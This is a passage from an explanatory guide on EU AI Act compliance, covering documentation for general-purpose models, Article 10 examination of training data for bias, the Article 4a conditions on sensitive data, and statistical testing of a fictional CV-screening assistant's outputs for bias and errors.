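A provider may scale its quality management system to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour needed for compliance. The 2026 amendment extended a simplified version, previously available only to microenterprises, to all small and medium-sized enterprises. Every provider must keep the technical file and the quality documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the AI system's release.

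### Documentation for general-purpose models

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a model provider's documentation goes to three different readers.

The most detailed file goes only on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to the national authorities. Its minimum contents, set by Annex XI, include the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training methods, computing power and energy consumption, as well as the origin and selection of the data and any methods used to detect bias in them. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must add its evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, describe its adversarial testing. Most of this additional material belongs in the separate Model Report that the Code of Practice requires for such models.

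Companies that intend to build on the model receive a shorter set of information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires this to include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the means of integration, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type, origin and curation of the data.

The public receives only a summary of the content used for training, which must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office. The template defines broad categories of sources, such as public datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. An outsider can learn from the summary that a provider trained its model on user data, but cannot examine that data for errors or bias.

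The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) combines the contents of Annexes XI and XII, apart from the additions for systemic risk, in a Model Documentation Form. The form specifies who receives each item:

| Item in the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of data source, and data curation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
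| Number of parameters | Exact to two figures | Range | Range |
| Computing power used for training | Exact to two figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Design of the training process, and reasons for it | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technical means of integration | No | No | Yes |

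Companies that sign the Code promise to keep the form up to date and to keep old versions for ten years after release. They give downstream providers the part of the form meant for them without waiting for a request. When the AI Office requests information, it must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may ask only for the items it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office.

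The form's suggested lengths are 400 words on the training process, 300 on data curation and 20 on the architecture. That may be enough for a supervisor who wants an overview and can ask for more, but nobody could reconstruct what the provider did from answers this short.

A more serious weakness is that the form has no field for test results. Article 53 requires the authorities' file to include "the results of its evaluation", but Annex XI lists evaluation results only for models with systemic risk, and the form follows the annex. The provider of a model without systemic risk could therefore complete every field without reporting any test results. It would probably still fall short of Article 53, because the annex sets only a minimum. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not follow the Code, or a harmonised standard once one exists,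 must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from preparing the file for authorities and from informing downstream providers. This is presumably because anyone can inspect and test a model whose weights are public. But public weights do not reveal what the training data contained or which faults the developer found.

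### How evidence passes down the chain

The European Commission's *Recital 101* justifies the documentation rules on the grounds that downstream providers need to understand a model both to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties. The information listed in Annex XII serves the first need better than the second. It covers how to connect to the model and how much text the model can process, but not known faults, test results or differences in performance between groups of people.

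Article 53 goes further than the annex by requiring information that gives downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables them to comply with the Act. Under the Code, the firm can therefore ask for any further information it needs for this purpose. The model provider must answer within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances, but may withhold trade secrets. A request for the model's error rates on CVs in different languages seems reasonable under this rule, but the provider may never have measured them.

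Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 25(4) will add a second route. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its model and other components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. Because the duty binds both sides, a small firm that accepts a model company's standard terms may itself be in breach if they lack these provisions. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms, which would help firms with little bargaining power.

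Suppliers of free and open-source tools do not need the written agreement required by Article 25(4), unless the tool is a general-purpose model. So a developer whose open-source model is exempt from the Article 53 duty to inform downstream providers still appears to owe help under Article 25(4) to anyone who builds a high-risk system on it. It is unclear how this would work for a model that people can download anonymously, though perhaps the licence could serve as the written agreement.

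Article 25(2) covers cases in which a company takes over the provider's role, for example by turning a general chatbot into a hiring tool. The amended text specifies that the original provider must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The amendment will also allow authorities to fine companies that breach this duty or the one in Article 25(4).

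The original provider is exempt from the duty in Article 25(2) if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The exemption is defensible, since a company that forbids a use should not have to support it. But an employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot whose provider excluded hiring takes on the provider's duties and has no right under Article 25(2) to the documents or access it needs to fulfil them. The exemption is therefore a further reason not to repurpose a general chatbot, and it gives chatbot providers another incentive to exclude high-risk uses in their terms.

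Even a willing supplier cannot foresee every product that others will build with its model. *TechOps* (2025), a set of documentation templates for the Act, therefore uses separate files for the model and the product. The developer completes the model's file without full knowledge of later uses, and the downstream company writes its own file, which refers back to the model's. The templates also encourage downstream companies to add their product to a list of known uses in the model's file. The developer could then learn of uses it had not considered and might test the model for them.

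### How much a file proves

A complete file shows that a provider designed a process and recorded it. Reliable dates can also show that the screening firm did not choose its 3% limit to fit the results, if it set the limit in March and ran its tests in May.

The risk file gives the firm's own report of how the system behaved in a test, so an assessor who wants to rely on the figure of 4 CVs in 400 has to inspect the log or repeat the test. Even a correct figure applies only to the version the firm tested. If the model supplier releases an update the next day, the file still contains the old result until the firm repeats its tests.

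Gaps in a file are often more informative than its contents, because a provider can keep excellent records of a poor product, but one that cannot say what it tested probably tested little. Contradictions are also useful, such as when a provider assumes in its risk file that recruiters read every CV but promises in its sales brochure that they will not have to.

Published documentation has many gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major AI companies on what they disclose, found an average of about 41 out of 100. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so most of the earlier improvement disappeared. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle of the ranking. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the index did considerably better, which suggests low scores partly reflect a lack of effort.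 Changes in the companies or questions covered can also move the average, so the fall does not prove that each company became more secretive.

Model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models, often have gaps in the parts that matter most for an audit. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues of a large number of these cards, which found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

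Neither finding measures compliance with the Act. The 2024 analysis predates the duties for models, and the index appeared in December 2025, when the Commission could not yet enforce them. Most of the required documentation is also confidential. Article 53 requires a provider to publish only the training summary, so a company that publishes little may still have a thorough file for the AI Office.

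*MetaGAI* is a benchmark for generating model and data cards automatically. A language model can easily fill an empty section on limitations with plausible text, so missing sections may become rarer even if testing does not improve. Assessors will then learn less from whether a section exists and will have to ask for the test logs behind it.

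## Examining the data for bias

A provider needs to examine its training data separately for bias, because even an accurate description of the data may not reveal it. Article 10 will make this examination compulsory, but only for high-risk systems. The examination often requires sensitive personal data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, so data protection law limits what a provider can find out.

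### What Article 10 requires

The amended text of *Article 10*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers training, validation and testing data. A model learns from training data, and developers use validation data to adjust the system. They keep testing data apart for an independent evaluation before release. Under paragraph 1, if developing a high-risk system involves training a model, the data sets must meet the criteria in the paragraphs that follow.

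Paragraph 2 lists eight practices, which must suit the system's intended purpose. The entries for the CV-screening assistant are fictional.

| Point | Practice | What the screening firm might record |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | Why it trains on recruiters' past decisions and not on later performance in the job |
| (b) | Collection and origin of the data, and the original purpose of personal data | Five employers collected the applications to fill vacancies |
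| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | How it turned recruiters' notes into "invited" or "rejected" |
| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | That an invitation is a sign of a suitable applicant |
| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability | Whether 100,000 applications cover the jobs its customers advertise |
| (f) | Examination for possible biases | Whether recruiters invited some groups less often |
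| (g) | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | Changes to the data or labels, with the reasons |
| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and ways to address them | Too few applications from one of the countries where it sells |

Point (d) deserves more attention than it is likely to get. An invitation to interview reflects a recruiter's opinion of an applicant, so a model that learns to predict invitations also learns the recruiter's prejudices.

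Point (f) covers only biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It emphasizes feedback, where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If the firm retrains the assistant each year on the applicants recruiters invited with its help, a small initial bias can grow.

The Act does not define "bias", as van Bekkum (2024) pointed out in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. The word could cover a calculation error, a data set with too many men or a service that few members of some ethnic groups use. Article 10 also does not specify which biases a provider must correct or to what extent. Van Bekkum saw a case for a general duty like this, because the right correction depends on context, but he worried that smaller providers would not know what to do without guidance.

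Paragraph 3 requires data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and gaps. The qualifier covers only errors and gaps, so a firm can excuse a few misread CVs by saying that nobody could have found them all, but it cannot use that excuse for a missing group. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. A combination of data sets may meet these criteria, so the firm can fill a gap in one with another.

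Under Article 10(4), the data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. Van Bekkum gives the example of a hiring system that a Greek provider rents to a Dutch employer, and doubts that one system can serve several countries without adjustment. The provider would need to know how the employer uses the system, but Article 10 does not oblige employers to share that information.

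The amendment deleted paragraph 5, on sensitive data, and moved its content to Article 4a. Under paragraph 6, only the testing data have to meet these requirements if a system is developed without training models.

### A check on 100,000 old applications

Suppose the firm wants to sell its assistant for technical and administrative jobs in Germany and Austria. It compares its fine-tuning data with the applicants it expects, using its customers' figures on current applicants. Census figures would be a poorer benchmark because applicants for these jobs differ from the general population. All the numbers in this example are invented.

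| Group | Applications | Share of the data | Share of expected applicants | Ratio of the shares | Invited to interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 31,000 | 31% | 48% | 0.65 | 14% |
| Men | 69,000 | 69% | 52% | 1.33 | 20% |
| Aged 50 or over | 6,000 | 6% | 18% | 0.33 | 9% |
| Women aged 50 or over | 900 | 0.9% | 8% | 0.11 | 7% |
| Applicants in Austria | 2,000 | 2% | 15% | 0.13 | 18% |

A ratio of 1 would mean that a group's share of the data matches the share of applicants the firm expects it to make up. Article 10 sets no minimum, but a ratio of 0.11 is hard to defend. Only 63 of the 900 applications from older women led to invitations, so the model has few successful applications from this group to learn from.

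The firm could weight the applications so that each woman's counts 48/31 ≈ 1.55 times and each man's 52/69 ≈ 0.75 times. This corrects the shares of women and men, but not the invitation rates in the last column. In the weighted data, recruiters still invite 14% of women and 20% of men, and the model can learn this difference. For older women the weight would be almost 9, so the peculiarities of a few hundred CVs would have far too much influence.

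Men and women may have applied for different jobs, so the gap in invitations does not prove discrimination. Suppose the firm separates technical jobs from administrative ones. Recruiters invited 22% of the men and 21% of the women who applied for technical jobs, and 15% of the men and 11% of the women who applied for administrative jobs. Women applied mostly for administrative jobs, where invitations were rarer, which explains part of the overall gap. But the four-point difference within administrative jobs remains, and with 40,000 applications it is far too large to be due to chance. The firm has to find out what caused it before training a model to imitate those decisions.

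The firm could also collect more applications from older women and from Austria, or narrow the assistant's intended purpose. Under Article 10, representativeness depends on that purpose, so a firm that sells the assistant only in Germany does not need Austrian data, as long as its sales material matches this limit.

The risk is familiar in recruitment. Amazon abandoned an AI recruiting tool it had developed on unrepresentative data, according to a 2018 Reuters report that van Bekkum cites.

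### The data behind the model

The firm can examine its fine-tuning data because it holds them. But if the underlying model is the 400-billion-parameter one from the earlier examples, that model also learned from 15 trillion tokens of text that the firm has never seen. The 100,000 applications contain about 200 million tokens, or 1/75,000 of that amount. Article 10 does not mention pre-training data, and lawyers can read it in different ways.

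On a broad reading, the firm is responsible for all the data. Paragraph 1 covers systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data", and a language model is a product of such training, whoever carried it out. The article's purpose supports this reading, since bias harms a rejected applicant just as much when it comes from another company's data. The broad reading also gives a larger role to the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the firm and the model's supplier.

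On a narrow reading, Article 10 covers only the data that the firm itself used. The criteria apply "whenever such data sets are used", and paragraph 2 ties the required practices to the intended purpose of the high-risk system. The model company collected its text for no particular purpose, and it is hard to say what would make a large part of the web "sufficiently representative" of Austrian job applicants. Van Bekkum leans towards the narrow reading in his example of a small insurer that fine-tunes a large AI firm's system. He writes that if the insurer becomes the provider, it may have to remove biases from the fine-tuning data, while the original developer is perhaps a supplier with a duty to cooperate.

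A firm that only writes instructions for a bought-in model would have a weak argument that, under paragraph 6, Article 10 applies only to its testing data because it trains nothing itself. Paragraph 6 refers to systems that do not use training techniques, such as those built from hand-written rules, rather than to providers that leave the training to somebody else. Accepting the argument would also reward firms for not fine-tuning, although their products would inherit the same biases from the model.

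The broad reading would require something a small firm cannot do, and the narrow one would leave unexamined what may be the largest source of bias. A compromise seems more workable. The firm would examine all the data it controls and ask the supplier how it selected and filtered the rest and which bias checks it ran. The firm would then record what it could not find out as a shortcoming under point (h). That point also requires the firm to identify how the shortcoming can be addressed, so the firm would have to test the assistant's outputs for the biases it could not look for in the data. The Commission has not yet settled the question, but the guidelines it must issue on Articles 8 to 15 would be the natural place to do so.

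Even a cooperative supplier may have little information to share about its training data. Much pre-training text comes from web scraping, the automated copying of websites, and usually includes personal data. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published draft advice on scraping. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that companies filter out certain categories of data, avoid websites that structurally contain certain types of data, and replace or anonymise personal data where feasible. This protects privacy, but a company that has removed information about religion or health can no longer count how often different groups appear in its data. The filters could also introduce bias, for example by excluding forums where people with a particular illness write.

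Outside high-risk uses, the provider of a general-purpose model has much lighter duties. Annex XI requires it to describe its methods for detecting identifiable biases only "where applicable", which probably allows a provider that used no such method to say so and do nothing more. The Act does not expressly require the provider to remove a bias it finds. The screening firm has to ask for this description.

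### Why the examination needs sensitive data

The firm's table has rows for sex and age but none for ethnic origin. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally bans the processing of special categories of personal data. Van Bekkum notes that these categories overlap with four of the six grounds on which EU equality directives prohibit discrimination: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The other two, sex and age, fall outside the ban. So for most characteristics protected by these directives, a provider cannot simply record who belongs to which group.

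A system can still be biased after sensitive information is removed from its data, because other details can stand in for that information. Van Bekkum describes a fictional agency, modelled on a real Dutch case, that looks for fraud among students who claim the higher grant for living away from home. Its system uses the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. Each of these may correlate with ethnicity, but the agency can find out only if it knows the students' ethnicity. Public averages for each postcode are unlikely to help, because they describe all residents, not just the students who receive grants.

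The GDPR allows processing with explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and a job applicant may fear that refusing will cost them the job. Other exceptions that might apply need a basis in EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that provided such a basis for correcting bias in AI. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act created one, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a.

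### The conditions in Article 4a

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias under Article 10(2), and with appropriate safeguards. It must also comply with the GDPR and meet six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
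- (b) The provider restricts re-use by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- (c) It controls and documents access, and admits only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality.
- (d) It does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them have access in any other way.
- (e) It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
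- (f) Its records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Condition (a) is difficult to apply because a provider normally needs a sample of real data before it can generate synthetic data that represent real applicants. Van Bekkum therefore expects that even providers who end up using synthetic data may have to rely on the exception.

He takes the meaning of "strictly necessary" from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The provider must choose the least intrusive of the suitable methods and define its purpose precisely. It has to decide in advance which biases it is looking for and how finding them helps prevent discrimination. It should also use a sample where that is enough.

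A standard calculation gives the sample size. Suppose the firm wants to know whether recruiters invited an ethnic minority less often than other applicants. Under the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), it needs about N applicants:

N ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁)/s + p₂(1 − p₂)/(1 − s)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, s is the minority's share of applicants, p₁ is its invitation rate, and p₂ is the rate for everyone else. If s is 10% and the firm wants to detect a difference between invitation rates of 15% and 20%, it needs a sample (N) of about 4,600. It would therefore struggle to show that it strictly needed the ethnic origin of all 100,000 applicants.

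A provider still has to obtain data on people's ethnicity. It can ask people, appeal for volunteers or infer ethnicity from other details, but van Bekkum thought it unclear whether providers would succeed. People who answer may differ from those who do not, and a guess based on a surname can be wrong. Ethnicity also means different things in different countries, and experts disagree on whether people should classify themselves or providers should apply fixed criteria.

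Condition (e) causes a further problem for generative products. If the firm deletes its sensitive data after correcting a bias and the supplier replaces the model six months later, the firm can't repeat the comparison without collecting the data again. Van Bekkum thought the legislators ruled out continuous monitoring to prevent companies from keeping such data indefinitely.

### Who may now use sensitive data

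Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions, and the processing must be strictly necessary to deal with the kinds of bias named in Article 10(2)(f). The article states that this creates no duty to look for bias.

The permission already applies, although the high-risk duties do not. Companies have been able to use Article 4a since the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, because the article is in Chapter I of the Act, which has applied since February 2025. The European Union's legislators wrote in the preamble that they wanted providers to be able to prepare lawfully for the high-risk requirements. The screening firm can examine its data now and has a year to correct what it finds.

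The legislators' two further reasons are that biases can result from what deployers do and can occur in systems outside the high-risk class, such as some tools that score applications for public permits or licences. Van Bekkum discusses the example of a Dutch dating app. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the company was allowed and obliged to change its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But dating apps are not high-risk, so the company could not have used the old exception to obtain the data it needed, an obstacle that Article 4a removes.

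The data protection authorities supported the extension in principle when it was still a proposal. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, accepted that undetected bias can harm more people than the processing does, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted in January 2026, warned against abuse and asked for several changes. The legislators accepted some of them.

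| What the authorities asked for | The final text |
|---|---|
| Restore "strictly necessary", which the Commission had weakened to "necessary" or "necessary and proportionate" | Restored for everyone |
| Limit the extension to the biases covered by Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Uses the wording of point (f) |
| Limit it to cases where the possible harm is serious enough | No separate test of seriousness |
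| Give specific examples of systems outside the high-risk class | One example in the preamble, on permits and licences |
| Clarify whether "may" implies a duty | No duty |

Article 4a lifts the ban on using sensitive data, but the GDPR separately requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data. Van Bekkum thought the most plausible basis was the provider's legal obligation under Article 10(2) to examine its data. A company that tests voluntarily has no such obligation, and the screening firm will have none until December 2027. Both would probably have to rely on legitimate interest, which means informing people and letting them object. If many people in one group object, the data may stop being representative.

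The data protection authorities see themselves as the main supervisors of processing under Article 4a, so a provider may have to satisfy them as well as the authority that checks its product. The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. An EDPB official said these would cover bias detection and include concrete examples, according to *A view from Brussels* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The rules may change again, because a second package of amendments would also revise the GDPR. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, expects the two packages to further alter the relationship between the laws.

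### Letting an outsider see the data

Condition (d) could hinder independent audits. In ordinary language, an outside auditor is one of the "other parties" who are not allowed to access the sensitive data. But an auditor who cannot see which applicants belong to which group has to trust the provider's comparison.

Two arrangements might get around this, though neither is certain to. The auditor could work as a processor, the GDPR's term for someone who handles data on a company's behalf and under its instructions. The GDPR does not count processors as third parties, and a provider could argue that Article 4a doesn't either. The argument has some merit, since a literal reading of the article might even forbid a provider to store the data with a cloud company. But an auditor who works under the provider's instructions is less independent. Alternatively, the auditor could write the analysis,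 have the provider run it and receive only the totals. That keeps the data inside the company, but the auditor would need another way to check that the group labels are correct.

Van Bekkum read the same condition in the old Article 10(5) as ruling out platforms for sharing sensitive data, though he did not discuss auditors. He thought a provider could still receive data from an organisation that had collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office, and suggested a trusted third party as an additional safeguard. So the rule may limit what data a provider can share more than what it can receive.

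Building a product on another company's model creates a further obstacle, because the screening firm sends CVs to the model supplier through the API whenever it runs a test. It can keep the list of applicants' ethnic origins on its own computers, but a CV may itself mention a disability or voluntary work for a church. If the firm relies on Article 4a for these CVs, sending them to the supplier might breach condition (d). Invented CVs would avoid the problem, and condition (a) requires the firm to use them if they work well enough.

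The extension to deployers helps less than it might for the same reason. An employer may now examine its own applicants' sensitive data for bias, but condition (d) appears to stop it from passing those data to the screening firm, which can change the assistant.

### What the data cannot show about the outputs

Suppose the firm has corrected its data completely, so that every group appears in the right proportion and recruiters' past decisions show no unexplained gaps. The assistant may still give women lower scores, because the underlying model learned to associate some jobs with men or because the firm has given it standing instructions to look for "uninterrupted experience". Skewed data, in turn, may have little effect if the fine-tuning barely changes how the model scores. A bias in the data is therefore a good reason to test for the same bias in the scores, but it does not show whether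 the scores will be affected or by how much.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) separates checks on data from checks on the model, the company's processes and the final product, including how people interact with it. A Dutch dating app that recommended people partly based on likes from similar users illustrates why this separation matters. Van Bekkum found it unclear whether the app's bias came from the data, the algorithm or the mix of people who had joined. Repairing the data set might have changed nothing, whereas changing how the app presented users to each other, or advertising to attract more members of some ethnic groups, might have worked.

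The law is less clear about using sensitive data to test a product's behaviour than about using them to examine data sets. Van Bekkum read the old exception as covering only biases in the training, validation and testing data, and not those in the finished model or its context of use. For providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a still refers to Article 10(2), which concerns data sets, while for everyone else it refers to possible biases in general. Read literally, this allows the maker of a dating app to use sensitive data to test how its product treats people, but allows the maker of a hiring tool to use them only to examine its data. The hiring firm can reply that Article 10 includes testing data, and that group labels in a test set have little use except to compare the system's results across groups. The firm's reading is more sensible, because the literal one would give the least freedom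 to the companies that have a duty to find bias.

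## Testing outputs for bias and errors

A provider has to run a system to see how it treats people, though examining data can reveal what the system may have learned. In a controlled test, the provider chooses the inputs, changes one thing at a time and measures how the outputs change. The Act will require such tests for high-risk systems, but it lets the provider decide what to measure and what result is good enough.

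### The legal duty to test

Under Article 9(6), in the European Commission's online edition, testing is meant to find the most suitable measures against risks. It must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Paragraph 8 allows testing at any time during development but requires it before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

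The Act does not explain what makes a threshold probabilistic, but a sensible reading is that the threshold has to allow for chance. A firm could do this by requiring 95% confidence that the gap between men and women is below 3 points. Only requiring the measured gap to stay below 3 points ignores how few people the firm may have tested.

The words "prior defined" matter just as much, because a firm that compares ten groups on five measures has 50 results and can nearly always find a few favourable ones for its file after testing.

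The European Commission's *Article 15* adds that a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The article sets no minimum levels of accuracy, robustness or resilience, and only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

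*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) warns that assessors will evaluate systems inconsistently if a law demands fairness but names no method, benchmark or tool. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act contains no quantified fairness metrics and warns that, without clearer guidance, AI systems may perpetuate existing biases. But a single limit for every use would make little sense, because an error rate that is tolerable in a tool for sorting job applications could be disastrous in a medical device. A standard could still prescribe how to measure bias and errors and how to report uncertainty, while letting the limit vary by use.

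Until then, much depends on judgement. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented its error rates, from those that need an assessment in context, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the use.

### Testing for errors

The CV-screening assistant may write an explanation that credits an applicant with a qualification the CV does not mention. If the firm checks 300 explanations by hand and finds no such error, the true error rate could still be almost 1%, because a system that errs in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 checks without a mistake. Among 100,000 applications, a 1% error rate would mean 1,000 wrong explanations. In general, if n independent checks find no error, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

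Robustness concerns how well a system performs when its inputs change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine and gets images that differ from the system's training data. To test this, the firm could submit the same CV with typing errors, in a different layout or with its sections reordered, and count how often the score changes. It should also submit the identical CV several times, since a language model may give different answers to the same input. Without this baseline, the firm cannot tell whether a score changed because of a different name or by chance.

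Buscemi and colleagues list further checks for Article 15, including stress-testing the system with extreme cases and comparing its stated confidence with its actual performance.

### Four ways to measure bias

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness. In the table, t is the share of qualified applicants the system selects, and f is the share of unqualified applicants it selects.

| Measure | Calculation | What counts as fair |
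|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Rate = selected ÷ all applicants in the group. Gap = rate A − rate B. Ratio = rate B ÷ rate A | A gap near 0, or a ratio near 1 |
| Equalised odds | t = selected and qualified ÷ all qualified; f = selected and unqualified ÷ all unqualified | t is the same in both groups, and so is f |
| Calibration | Share of qualified people among those with the same score | The share is the same in both groups |
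| Counterfactual test | Score with cue A − score with cue B, for the same CV | Changing the cue does not change the score |

Even specialists can get the definitions of fairness measures wrong. Teodorescu and colleagues define equalised odds by the true-positive and false-negative rates. But the false-negative rate is one minus the true-positive rate, so the second condition adds nothing to the first. The usual definition compares true-positive and false-positive rates across groups.

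Suppose the firm counts an applicant as selected if the assistant's score is 70 or more. The firm tests the assistant on 1,000 CVs from men and 1,000 from women, and experienced recruiters decide separately who is qualified. All the figures are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| CVs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 400 | 300 |
| Qualified and selected | 264 | 198 |
| Unqualified and selected | 36 | 42 |
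| Selection rate | 30% | 24% |
| t | 66% | 66% |
| f | 6% | 6% |
| Qualified people among those selected | 88% | 82.5% |

The selection rates for men and women differ by 6 points and their ratio is 0.80, which suggests bias against women. Yet the assistant satisfies equalised odds, since it selects qualified men and women at the same rate and wrongly selects unqualified men and women at the same rate. It fails on calibration, because a woman who scores 70 or more is less likely to be qualified than a man who does.

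The firm cannot repair all of this at once. If p is the share of qualified people in a group, the selection rate is p × t + (1 − p) × f. When t and f are the same for both groups, the gap in selection rates is therefore:

Gap = (p₁ − p₂) × (t − f) = (0.40 − 0.30) × (0.66 − 0.06) = 0.06

The gap disappears only if the groups contain equal shares of qualified people or if t equals f. If t equals f, the assistant selects qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, which makes it useless. Calibration also depends on p, because the share of qualified people among those selected is p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f). If the groups have equal error rates but different values of p, that share can be the same for both only if the assistant never selects an unqualified person.

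The firm therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most, and the technical file must explain the choice. Equalised odds and calibration both depend on correctly identifying who is qualified, which in hiring is usually a matter of opinion. If the recruiters wrongly judged 100 women to be unqualified, the equal error rates in the table would conceal their prejudice. Comparing selection rates avoids this problem but ignores real differences between applicants. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a survey of the field, cites earlier work arguing that no single metric can resolve bias in hiring.

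### How many CVs are enough

The 6-point gap is only an estimate. For independent CVs, the usual 95% interval is:

Gap ± 1.96 × √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of CVs in each group. With 1,000 CVs per group, the interval runs from about 2 to 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. With the same rates but only 100 CVs per group, it runs from about −6 to 18 points, which includes zero. Twenty versions of the same 50 CVs would not count as 1,000 independent CVs.

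Even with 1,000 CVs per group, the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.69 to 0.93, so the test cannot show whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80.

If the firm defines a pass as "no statistically significant difference", it has an incentive to test very few CVs, because that is the easiest way to pass. A better rule is that the whole confidence interval for the gap must lie within a limit the firm set beforehand. If that limit is 3 percentage points in either direction and the firm observes no gap, it needs about 1,700 CVs per group to pass at selection rates like these. Small groups require a much larger random sample. Women aged 50 or over were 8% of the expected applicants in the earlier example, so the sample would have to contain 12,500 CVs to include 1,000 from this group.

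A firm may also want more than one limit. In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) propose that a job-matching platform rework its recommendations when a fairness metric crosses a fixed threshold, and log smaller deviations so that they can influence later decisions. The platform would then not overlook small but persistent gaps just because they stay within the threshold.

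### Experiments that change only the name

A gap in selection rates may reflect differences between the CVs. Researchers therefore submit the same CV under different names to isolate the effect of a person's apparent sex or origin. They took this method from labour economists, who have used fictitious applications for decades to expose discrimination by human employers. In one American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the rate at which employers contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points.

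In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated such an experiment with fourteen language models. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 American job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The applicants in each pair had identical education and work history, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview.

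Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, 953 pairs favoured the White name and 443 the Black one, a gap of (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, compares the two counts b and c:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Of the thirteen newer models, nine favoured Black names over White names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. On sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that later training against bias overcorrected the older pattern, but their experiment did not test this.

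*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern for sex in an experiment on pay. The researchers turned 2,484 anonymous CVs into twelve versions each, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. They changed the name, title, pronouns, memberships and a few descriptive words, but kept work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated salaries in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

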